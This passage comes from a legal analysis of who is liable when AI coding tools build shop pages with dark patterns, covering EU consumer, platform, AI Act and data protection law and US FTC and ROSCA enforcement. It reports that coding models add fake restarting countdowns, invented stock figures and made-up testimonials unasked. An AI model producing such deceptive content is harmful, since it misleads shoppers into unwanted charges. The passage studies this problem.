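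German law offers another argument for holding a tool provider liable, even if it did not act for the shop. In a 2007 case about eBay sellers who offered media harmful to young people, the Federal Court of Justice held that a business that creates a serious risk of unfair conduct by others can itself act unfairly if it does not take possible and reasonable steps to limit that risk. eBay's duty arose once it knew of a specific unlawful listing. A tool provider that had received repeated complaints about countdowns that restart and changed nothing would be in a rather similar position.

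However, selling someone a tool is not normally acting on their behalf. Tiketa dealt with the ticket buyers itself, whereas the builder has no dealings with the shop's customers, does not know whether the stock claim is true and does not decide whether to publish it. The outcome of *RLvS* also favours suppliers. The Court held that the directive did not govern the newspaper's failure to label the articles, since the publisher was neither promoting its own product nor acting for the sponsors in the relevant sense.

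In cases about advertising intermediaries, the defendant is usually the advertiser. In *StWL* (2021), an agency had arranged for an electricity supplier's advertisements to appear in people's inboxes looking like emails, and the claimant sued the supplier. German law makes that easy, because a business is responsible for unfair conduct by its employees and agents even if it did not know of it. But in 2023 the Federal Court of Justice refused to hold Amazon responsible for a misleading article by a member of its affiliate programme, because the affiliate was running its own business on its own site. By that reasoning, the shop's page is part of the shop's business, and the owners cannot claim that it is part of the builder's.

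The argument for treating a supplier as a trader is strongest against a web agency that designs the sales page, chooses the pressure tactics and runs the site for its client. It is only somewhat weaker against a builder that hosts the site and keeps adjusting it to increase sales, much weaker against one that only exports code, and weaker still against a model developer with no connection to the shop. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on any such case, so a regulator that pursued a tool provider under the UCPD would be bringing a test case.

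### Who enforces the rules

Enforcement is mainly national and varies considerably. Consumer authorities in countries such as Italy and the Netherlands can investigate and impose fines themselves. Germany relies mostly on competitors and consumer associations, who send a warning letter and then ask a court for an injunction. A two-person shop there is more likely to receive a demand from a competitor's lawyer than to face a government investigation.

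National authorities also cooperate across borders through a network that the Commission coordinates. In a sweep published in January 2023, they examined 399 online shops for three types of dark pattern and found at least one type in 148 of them, including 42 that had countdown timers with fake deadlines. Such sweeps can cover many small shops cheaply, but any follow-up depends on the national authority. The Irish law firm A&L Goodbody reports year-on-year increases in cross-border investigations, more class actions across the EU and a series of Irish prosecutions over pricing.

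Consumers can also act for themselves. Since 2022 the UCPD has required member states to give victims of unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, an approved consumer association can seek an injunction or bring a joint claim for redress. Joint claims can help customers who will not sue individually over €108, but an association that has to finance its own lawsuit is unlikely to bring one worth €32,400 in total against the owners of a small shop, who may be unable to pay.

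This creates an enforcement gap when one tool has put the same countdown timer into thousands of shops. Each shop is too small to justify much enforcement effort, while the tool provider is large enough but may not be a trader.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The DFA proposal, COM(2026) 1100, would repeal the UCPD and replace it with a regulation. The European Commission states in its explanatory memorandum that the substance of the directive carries over, including the general clause and the existing blacklist. A regulation applies directly, without 27 national versions. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the more important reason for the switch is that the Commission wants to enforce some of the rules itself, which it can do only with directly applicable law.

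Article 10 would ban deceptive and manipulative interfaces. It would apply to traders "designing, organising or operating" them, and would also cover designs likely to "otherwise materially distort" consumers' economic behaviour. The wording comes from the DSA's ban for online platforms, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, including our shop. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach of Article 10 or any other rule in the new chapter on digital fairness would automatically be an unfair practice. A regulator would no longer have to prove separately that the trader lacked professional diligence, which is the main difficulty with the preselected plan.

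The blacklist would gain a part on deceptive design, with ten entries. The Next Web mentions false low-stock claims, preticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also mentions fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The Commission would make later changes through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation that does not require a full new law.

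| Feature of the shop's page | Main rule today | Under the DFA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting countdown | Blacklist, item 7; otherwise a misleading statement | Existing rules carry over; Article 10 also applies |
| "Only 3 left" | Misleading statement about availability | Blacklisted as a false low-stock claim |
| Preselected annual plan | General clause, unless the price or duration is unclear | Article 10; the blacklist entry on preticked add-ons may not cover a main product |
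| Buried cancellation link | Aggressive practice if the barrier is serious enough; stricter rules in some countries | A new duty to let subscribers cancel online in a few clicks |

The ban in Article 10 binds only traders, so it would reach the tool provider only if the provider counts as one, which is disputed. The article's word "designing" does fit the builder, which designed the page. As Sibony and colleagues summarise it, Article 29 prohibits any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. It would suit a case against a shop that technically offers a cancellation button but hides it. If Article 29 also binds only traders, it adds little against suppliers.

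The Commission did consider third parties in the case of influencers. Article 11(6) would require a business that uses an influencer to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencer follows the rules. Article 10, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes it, consists of the ban, the blacklist and the power to extend it, with no similar duty for interface suppliers. Even if legislators extended the influencer rule to those suppliers, the duty would fall on the shop, and a two-person business cannot negotiate terms with an app builder as a large brand can with an influencer.

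Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 of the proposal covers traders who offer consumers software that can conclude contracts for them, such as a shopping assistant. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice. Article 26 would not apply to a coding tool that builds a page for a shop, because the tool does not conclude contracts for consumers. But Article 26 does show that the Commission is willing to place design duties directly on the supplier of an AI system when that supplier deals with consumers.

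The Commission's own fines, of up to 6% of turnover, apply only to widespread infringements with a "Union dimension". Under the present rules on cross-border cooperation, that means harm in at least two thirds of the member states, together containing at least two thirds of the EU's population. A small shop will hardly ever meet that threshold, but a popular app builder could if the courts accepted that it was a trader.

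### Criticism and the state of the proposal

Nobody seems to dispute that existing law already prohibits many dark patterns, but there is disagreement about whether more legislation is needed. In a joint statement on 12 November, the retail associations EuroCommerce, Ecommerce Europe and Independent Retail Europe argued that the current framework is largely adequate and that authorities should enforce it better. They said the proposal would overburden honest retailers, but they were open to a stronger role for the Commission if its powers were clearly defined and proportionate. *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns* (Peters, 2026), written for the technology industry association CCIA, had made a similar case before the proposal's text appeared.

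Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights organisation EDRi, draws the opposite conclusion. She agrees that dark patterns are often unlawful already, but notes that they have still spread because regulators need complex legal assessments to establish unfairness. The shop's four features partly support her argument, since the preselected plan is harder to deal with than the false stock claim because the stock claim is on a list and the plan is not. Her main complaint is that the proposal still leaves consumers to protect themselves in other areas, above all from addictive features, which companies would only have to let them switch off. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, supports the proposal.

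Sibony and colleagues welcome the delegated acts but think the power is too narrow, since the Commission could update only the digital parts of the blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog suggests the power may instead be too broad, because the EU treaties bar the Commission from using delegated acts to change the essential elements of a law, and a new outright ban might be an essential element. If a court agreed, the Commission could not easily update the list to cover new dark patterns that future coding models produce.

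The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the first arguments in Parliament have been about other parts of the text. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, fears the switch for addictive features will become another cookie banner. The rules would apply 12 months after the final regulation enters into force. If the two institutions agreed on a text by the end of 2027, which would be fairly quick, shops would have to comply from about the end of 2028. The UCPD remains the law until then.

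## EU rules for platforms, website hosts and AI providers

Consumer law applies to the two-person shop, but it may not apply to the company that sold the shop its coding tool. The EU also has two laws aimed at technology companies. The DSA covers businesses that store or transmit other people's content, and the AI Act covers companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally. Both laws ban manipulation, but neither ban fits a coding tool well. For a tool provider that hosts its customers' sites, the DSA's hosting rules are a greater legal risk than either ban.

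### The ban on dark patterns on online platforms

Article 25 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) prohibits online platform providers from building or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially interferes with their freedom to make an informed choice. These users include businesses, which the UCPD does not protect.

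An online platform stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. Social networks and marketplaces are platforms, but the two-person shop is not, because it publishes its own offers on its own site. Adding a customer review section would probably not make the shop a platform, since the definition excludes minor features that depend on the main service. Recital 13, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the DSA's articles, gives an online newspaper's comments section as an example of such a feature.

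If the owners asked the same builder for a marketplace where other small producers could sell their goods, the new site would be an online platform because it would publish the sellers' listings at their request. Article 25 would still not bind the owners at first, because Article 19 exempts micro and small enterprises, meaning those with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. A marketplace that outgrows these limits has another 12 months before the ban applies.

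The ban may not apply to dark patterns aimed at consumers, even on a large marketplace. Article 25(2) excludes "practices covered by" the UCPD or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and lawyers disagree about what "covered" means. On one reading, the UCPD covers every commercial practice towards consumers, so Article 25 protects only other users, such as the marketplace's sellers. It would prohibit, for example, a seller's dashboard that hides the switch for turning off paid promotion. On a narrower reading, the UCPD covers only the practices it prohibits, so Article 25 can prohibit manipulative designs that the UCPD permits.

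The narrower reading is better for consumers, but the UCPD's general clause is so broad that it is hard to think of a design that only Article 25 would prohibit. A countdown timer that restarts breaches the UCPD, so Article 25 would not apply to it under either reading.

In a November report on how the DSA fits with other laws, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that enforcement is harder because it is unclear which dark patterns fall outside the UCPD. The Commission can issue guidelines on Article 25, for instance on services that are harder to leave than to join, but it has not done so. The proposed DFA would largely avoid this uncertainty by applying a similar ban to every trader.

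The Commission designated ChatGPT, which Krauß and colleagues' volunteers used to build their shoe shops, as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Article 25 does not apply to search engines, but OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, which include negative effects on consumer protection. These duties begin four months after designation, so they are only now taking effect, and it is unclear whether they cover ChatGPT's coding features as well as its search function.

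The risk assessments may not achieve much. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue in a May 2026 brief on the DSA Observatory's website that, in three rounds of assessments, the large platforms rarely dealt meaningfully with risks from their own designs and tended to blame users who posted harmful content.

### How authorities have used the ban

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including one of Article 25. X sold users a blue checkmark that looked like proof of identity, although it did not check who they were. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, explains that the DSA does not require platforms to verify their users. X breached Article 25 by suggesting that it had done so.

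*European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) reports that this was the Commission's first decision finding a breach of the DSA and that it came nearly two years after proceedings opened. X sold the badge to consumers, and other consumers relied on it, so arguably the UCPD covered the practice and Article 25 did not apply. The Commission did not discuss that argument in its decision.

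X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would end the breach, according to EU Reporter. It has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US Justice Department announced in September 2026 that it had applied to support X's case, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to remedy the other two breaches, which concerned advertising records and researchers' access to data.

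The Commission's case against Meta ended without a fine. In October 2025 it took the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram made illegal content too difficult to report, partly through dark patterns, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promised changes legally binding. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and that Meta will remove "emotionally manipulative" wording, such as suggestions that users consult a lawyer before reporting. Meta has four months to comply.

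A separate case against Meta concerns addictive design. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports preliminary findings from July 2026 that could lead to a fine of up to $12 billion. *DSA tracker #8* (datalawgy) reports that Ireland's media regulator has raised concerns under Article 25(1) about designs that may stop people from choosing a feed not based on profiling.

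The two largest DSA fines were for illegal products, not dark patterns. The EU fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*).

It is less certain whether private claimants can rely on Article 25. Albert, Sax and Helberger say that the DSA's rules on dark patterns give consumers no concrete rights against platforms. That seems too pessimistic, since Article 54 allows users to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court also ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed not based on profiling as their chosen setting. The court treated switching users back to the profiled feed as a prohibited dark pattern. Meta said it would appeal. Peers notes that the EU courts have not yet settled whether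 such private enforcement is possible.

All these cases concern large platforms' own interfaces, so they offer little guidance on the liability of a company that writes and stores interfaces for other businesses.

### When the tool provider also hosts the page

A tool provider probably does not become an online platform by hosting customers' finished sites, as Vercel does. Under recital 13, web hosting that serves as infrastructure for someone else's site does not count as dissemination to the public. A gallery where users share their projects might be a platform, but Article 25 would then apply to the gallery, not to the shops the provider hosts.

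The provider is still a host, and Article 6 exempts hosts from liability for information they store at a customer's request, as long as they do not actually know about the illegal content. Against a claim for damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it.

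A general suspicion that some customers use fake countdowns does not count as knowledge. Article 8 prohibits authorities from imposing on hosts a general duty to monitor what they store. Under Article 7, a host does not lose its exemption merely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A provider can therefore scan its customers' sites for countdowns that restart, but if it finds one, it has knowledge and must act.

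#### Notices from customers and competitors

Anyone can give a host the necessary knowledge by sending it a notice. Article 16 requires every host, however small, to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content, which includes information that breaks consumer law. The notice should give the exact web address and explain why the content is illegal. It gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

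That condition makes notices more useful against some of the shop's four features than others.

| Feature | What a visitor could put in a notice | Would the host probably have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting countdown | Instructions to reload the page, or a short video | Yes, because the clock is visibly false |
| "Only 3 left" | Usually just a suspicion; stronger if the number stays the same after several orders | Not without evidence about the stock |
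| Preselected annual plan | A screenshot | No, if the price and duration are clear, because the legal question is difficult |
| Buried cancellation link | The route to the link and the number of clicks | Perhaps in Germany if the required cancellation button is missing; less likely elsewhere |

The host could disable the countdown or ask the owners to correct it promptly, without having to take down the whole shop. If it asked the owners and then just waited for a reply, it would risk losing the exemption.

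A notice about a countdown on one shop's page gives the host knowledge of that countdown only, even if the same code is running on thousands of other sites. A court order might go further, because Article 6 does not prevent courts from ordering a host to stop or prevent an infringement. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the Court of Justice accepted that a national court could order a host to remove posts identical or equivalent to one already found illegal, provided the host could find them without making its own legal assessment.

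Identical countdown code seems well suited to such an order, because a countdown timer that restarts on every reload is false wherever it appears. Nobody seems to have sought such an order against a tool provider.

#### Can a host that wrote the page be neutral?

The provider's software wrote nearly all of the page, which the analysis so far has treated as supplied by the shop and merely stored by the provider. Article 6 protects the storage of information "provided by" the customer. Under recital 18, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the host itself, or a host whose active role gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information.

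Two Court of Justice judgments support the view that a provider loses the hosting exemption if it generates the page. Both concerned the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, but the DSA kept that directive's hosting exemption almost unchanged.

- In *Google France* (2010), luxury brands and others complained about search advertisements that appeared when people typed in their trademarks. The Court left it to the national court to decide whether Google was neutral, but said that Google's role in drafting the advertisers' messages was relevant.
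- In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that a marketplace plays an active role if it helps sellers by optimising the presentation of their offers or by promoting them.

When a user asks an app builder for a page "optimised for conversion", the tool both drafts the sales message and optimises how the offer looks.

The provider would reply that no employee read the request or saw the page. It could cite *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), in which the Court held that automatically indexing videos and recommending them to users did not give YouTube knowledge of specific illegal uploads. It could also argue that the owners made the page theirs when they saw a preview and chose to publish it, just as a client makes a web agency's page its own by uploading it to a host.

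The argument about automation is weaker than it looks because the builder's software created the countdown itself, whereas YouTube's software sorted videos that other people had made. Recital 18 also refers to knowledge or control, and a provider that writes the system prompt and chooses the templates has considerable control even if nobody reads the output.

A German copyright case supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The case is not closely comparable, because the model had memorised the lyrics from its training data. But "a subscription page optimised for conversion" is also a simple prompt, and the user contributed just as little to the unlawful part of the output.

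The argument that the owners adopted the page is better, at least for features they could see and understand. A court might also consider the page piece by piece, because the exemption concerns particular information. The provider would then stay protected for text the owners typed themselves but could lose protection for a countdown the model added. The provider's position would be stronger if the owners had written "only 3 left" in their request than if the model had made it up.

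The Court of Justice has not decided whether a host can claim the exemption for content that its own generative AI wrote. Even without the exemption, the provider would not automatically be liable, because according to Recital 17 the exemption only determines when a host cannot be liable, and the basis for liability has to come from other law. A claimant would need to show that the provider was a trader under the UCPD, or rely on a national rule such as the German duty to limit serious risks of unfair conduct by others.

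A model developer that only supplies the model doesn't store the page. It therefore has no hosting duties for the page, and nobody can send it an Article 16 notice asking it to take the page down.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited companies from supplying or using certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban could cover both the tool provider, which puts the system on the market, and the shop, which uses it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

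The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques has four elements, and the requirement of an AI system already causes difficulty. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, recommendations or decisions. The coding tool meets this definition, with the shop's page as its output, but the finished page does not, because its countdown follows a fixed instruction and infers nothing. A regulator would therefore have to argue that the coding tool "deploys" a manipulative technique against shoppers who never use it.

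The wording allows that argument, because it does not require the affected person to deal with the AI system directly. But "deploys" more naturally describes a system that itself manipulates people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of someone's friend or relative in a scam. The case would be stronger against a builder whose model keeps rewriting the live page in response to visitors' behaviour than against one that delivers the code once, because the first builder's AI system would determine what visitors see.

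The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A fake countdown is deceptive in the ordinary sense, but "purposefully" seems to be an obstacle because neither the shop nor the tool provider wanted one. The guidelines interpret the word broadly, saying that a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody intended it to, for example because it learned them from training data that contained many instances. Lin and Krauß and colleagues explain dark patterns in AI-written pages in much the same way. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which might give "purposefully" more weight.

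The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A false stock claim that persuades someone to buy could meet this test, which is close to the UCPD's test for misleading practices.

Significant harm is probably the hardest element to prove. The decision must cause someone such harm or be reasonably likely to. Financial harm can count, but recital 29 refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts", and an unwanted €108 charge would hardly meet that description for most people. Under the guidelines, relevant factors include the harm's severity, scale, cumulative effects and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

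A regulator could add up the losses, because the ban also covers harm to a group of persons. The shop's 300 customers lost a total of €32,400, and if a thousand shops used the same generated page with the same result, the total would be €32.4 million. It is unclear whether many small losses can together amount to significant harm. The guidelines' reference to scale supports counting them together, but recital 29 weighs against this because it notes that consumer law already prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause economic harm, whether or not they involve AI.

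The ban is therefore poorly suited to an ordinary subscription page. It would fit better if a coding tool produced pages that led problem gamblers to lose their savings or sold people fake medical treatment. No regulator seems to have used the ban against a coding tool.

### Duties for model developers

The AI Act also regulates developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the language models behind coding tools. Since 2 August 2025, developers placing new models on the market have had to document them and give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. For models on the market before that date, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

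The duty to inform could matter to a tool provider. If a developer's own tests showed that its model often adds fake countdowns to sales pages, the developer would struggle to justify omitting this from its description of the model's limitations. But the Act does not specifically require developers to test for this.

Developers of the most powerful models have extra duties to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

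For each of these models, that chapter requires signatories to consider four specified risks, including "harmful manipulation". They must estimate how serious the risk is, decide in advance what level they would accept, add safeguards where needed and report the results to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting directed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It places particular emphasis on multi-turn conversations and on threats to democracy and fundamental rights. A popular coding model that puts misleading claims into many thousands of online shops affects a large population, but "strategic" is a poor description of behaviour that nobody planned.

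A developer could probably comply with the Code by testing whether its model can talk people into false beliefs, without asking it to build a checkout page. Chen and colleagues' method would fill that gap cheaply, since it needs only fixed prompts and people to label the results. Developers could use the method voluntarily, or the AI Office could encourage its use when reviewing the Code.

These duties are owed to public authorities, so a shopper who paid for an unwanted year's subscription could not get the money back from the model developer just by showing that its risk assessment did not cover web pages.

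### Consent screens and the GDPR

Coding tools also write cookie banners and sign-up forms, where a dark pattern may trick people into giving up personal data instead of money. The GDPR places the main responsibility on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. When a shop uses a consent screen, the controller is normally the shop.

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the controller must be able to prove it. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent to cookies. A shop whose generated banner contains such a box therefore has no valid consent, whoever wrote the code. It may have to stop using the data, and the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In January 2022, the French data protection authority announced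 fines under French cookie law of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them.

A tool provider that only hosts the shop's customer data is usually a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions and has its own duties, such as security. If the provider adds its own tracking code to the generated site and uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court held that a German clothing retailer was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting and transmitting visitors' data through the Like button on its site. The retailer had to obtain visitors' consent because it operated the site. By the same reasoning, the shop would remain responsible for the consent banner even if the tracking code came from the provider.

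Designing the banner does not normally make a company a controller. But in *IAB Europe* (2024), the Court held that an advertising industry association could be a joint controller because it set binding rules, partly for its own purposes, on how its members recorded and shared users' consent choices. A builder that offers a standard banner has less influence, unless it also decides how the consent data is shared among advertisers.

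The model developer has even less connection with the shop's processing. Recital 78 of the GDPR says that software producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account when developing their products, but the duty in Article 25 to build data protection into the design binds only controllers.

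## United States: FTC and state action against the business that runs the interface

If the two-person shop sells to Americans, its page must comply with the Federal Trade Commission Act and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces both. It can force the shop to change the page even if the owners didn't know anything was wrong. Whether they also have to pay depends on which law the page breaks and sometimes on what they knew.

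### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and has no exemption for small businesses. The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement that courts still use. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business meant to mislead anyone.

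The restarting countdown easily meets this test because it gives a false deadline for the offer, and a reasonable visitor has no reason to reload the page to check. A 2022 FTC staff report on dark patterns lists baseless countdown timers and false low-stock messages among its examples.

The message "Only 3 left" would be a problem even if the shop happened to have three left. The FTC expects a business to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the owners had none because the model invented the number.

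Unfairness is a separate test, which Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Intent is again irrelevant. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but it remains uncertain whether they can be combined in this way under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. In 2016 a federal judge in Seattle held that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents for in-app purchases their children made without permission.

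The preselected annual plan is probably not unfair if the page shows the price and duration clearly, because a customer can avoid the loss by choosing the other plan. The buried cancellation link is more likely to be unfair, because a member who looks for it and can't find it keeps paying.

### What ROSCA requires of a subscription page

ROSCA, passed in 2010, applies to internet sales with a "negative option", in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to be charged. The usual examples are automatic renewals and free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. ROSCA applies if the shop's annual plan renews automatically, but the FTC has to rely on Section 5 if the plan ends after a year.

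Before charging anyone, the shop must do three things:

- disclose all material terms clearly and conspicuously before it takes the customer's billing information;
- obtain the customer's express informed consent to the charge;
- provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

A business that fails to do any of these breaks ROSCA, whatever it intended.

A generated checkout that asks for a card number first and explains the renewal on the next screen violates the disclosure requirement, even if the explanation is entirely true. Neither owner would be likely to notice, but software could check the order of the screens.

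FTC staff advised in 2009 that sellers should not rely on a pre-checked box as evidence of consent. The shop could reply that its customers consented by pressing the order button after seeing the plan. That argument is decent if "$120 a year, renews automatically" appears beside the button, but poor if the page shows "$10 a month" in large type and puts the annual price and automatic renewal in a footnote.

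The Act doesn't define "simple", so a court would have to decide whether a small grey link several clicks deep qualifies. It may well not, but the large cases so far have concerned much longer cancellation processes.

### What the FTC can make the shop pay

For decades the FTC obtained refunds by suing directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), holding unanimously that Section 13(b) authorises injunctions but not monetary relief. For refunds, the FTC must now use other provisions, some of which require it to prove something about the defendant's state of mind.

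| What the FTC wants | Main legal basis | What it must prove about state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| An order to change the page | Section 5 or ROSCA | Nothing |
| Refunds for a breach of ROSCA or an FTC rule | Section 19 | Nothing |
| Refunds for other deceptive or unfair practices | Section 19, after a final order in the FTC's own administrative proceedings | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
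| Civil penalties for a breach of ROSCA or an FTC rule | Section 5(m) | The business knew that the conduct was unlawful, or the circumstances fairly imply that it did |
| Refunds from an owner or executive personally | Court decisions | Usually, the person knew of the deception or was recklessly indifferent to it |

As a result, the countdown, the clearest deception on the shop's page, is one of the hardest to recover money for. It violates Section 5 but does not by itself violate ROSCA. To obtain refunds for the countdown alone, the FTC would have to win an administrative case, wait for any appeals, and then persuade a federal court that the owners should have known they were being dishonest. Showing that the same page also broke ROSCA's rules on disclosure, consent or cancellation would be far quicker.

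If 300 American customers each lost $108, refunds would come to $32,400. Penalties could be much higher. The 2025 maximum was $53,088 per violation, so the theoretical limit is about $15.9 million if each charge counts as one violation. No court would impose that on two shop owners, because the Act requires courts to consider the owners' culpability, their ability to pay and how the penalty would affect their ability to stay in business.

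Invented testimonials are easier for the FTC to penalise because an FTC rule in force since October 2024 bans testimonials from people who do not exist. The rule also applies to a business that should have known that a testimonial it published about its own products was fake. A new shop that published reviews like those ChatGPT invented for Krauß and colleagues' shoe shop would struggle to argue that it could not have known they were fake, because it had never had the customers they quoted.

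### Amazon, Uber and Genesis Tech

The largest case so far concerned Amazon Prime. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon signed people up for the subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. It also sued three executives. On 25 September 2025, the fourth day of a jury trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The FTC said this consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people.

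The executives Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani pay nothing but must comply with the settlement order for three years, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The third executive, Russell Grandinetti, was no longer a defendant by the end of the case. Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025) reports that Amazon maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law".

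The order requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime, replacing one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon must also let members cancel by the same method they used to sign up, and the process cannot be difficult, costly or time-consuming. These terms bind only Amazon, but they are a reasonable indication of what the FTC expects from other sellers.

The FTC had strong evidence of knowledge. In documents that emerged before the trial, people at Amazon called subscription selling "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Such remarks could help prove the knowledge required for the civil penalty and connect executives personally with the conduct. The parties settled before the jury reached a verdict, so it is impossible to say how much the remarks increased the settlement.

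The FTC did not need those remarks to win its most useful ruling. A week before the settlement, Judge John Chun held that Amazon had acted illegally by collecting billing information before fully disclosing Prime's terms, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025). That breach depended on the order in which information appeared on the screen, and the same reasoning would apply to a checkout written by a model. The judge also rejected Amazon's argument that ROSCA was too vague, as Goodwin notes, but left the cancellation process to the jury. The settlement therefore left open how difficult cancelling can be before it is no longer "simple".

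The case against Uber may answer that question. The FTC sued the company in April 2025 over its Uber One subscription, and 21 states and the District of Columbia joined that December. In its announcement of the amended complaint, the FTC alleges that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions, and that Uber charged some people before their free trial had ended. Uber One had enrolled more than 28.7 million consumers by September 2024 and brought in about $935 million over two years, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission and 21 state attorneys general filed amended complaint*.

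Uber denies wrongdoing and says most cancellations take 20 seconds or less. In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, it acknowledged that before December 2024, customers within 48 hours of their next billing period had to contact support to cancel. That requirement was a business policy, so redesigning the cancel button would not have removed it.

Levine (2026), in *Uber One Class Action and FTC Lawsuit Over Sign-Ups*, lists a settlement conference on 26 January 2027 and a trial on 20 September 2027. The December 2025 complaint added a request for civil penalties, so the FTC will have to show what Uber knew or must have known. The FTC's announcement describes the screens and the customers' experiences but does not quote any internal messages.

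The Genesis Tech case is at an earlier stage. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Cracks Down on Alleged Quarter Billion Dollar Subscription Trap Enterprise* (2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the FTC announced that a federal court had temporarily halted the group's operations. The defendants are 15 companies and eight individuals, who allegedly sold subscriptions to fitness apps, PDF editors, horoscopes and other products while hiding the recurring charges. The FTC says the products took in nearly a quarter of a billion dollars worldwide between early 2023 and mid-2025.

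The FTC's announcement of that case doesn't quote internal messages either, but it describes companies that kept registering new identities and opening new merchant accounts to avoid fraud monitoring. If the FTC proves this, a court could infer knowledge from the behaviour alone, since a business that had made an honest mistake about a disclosure would not normally hide who it is.

### When a tool designed the page and nobody discussed it

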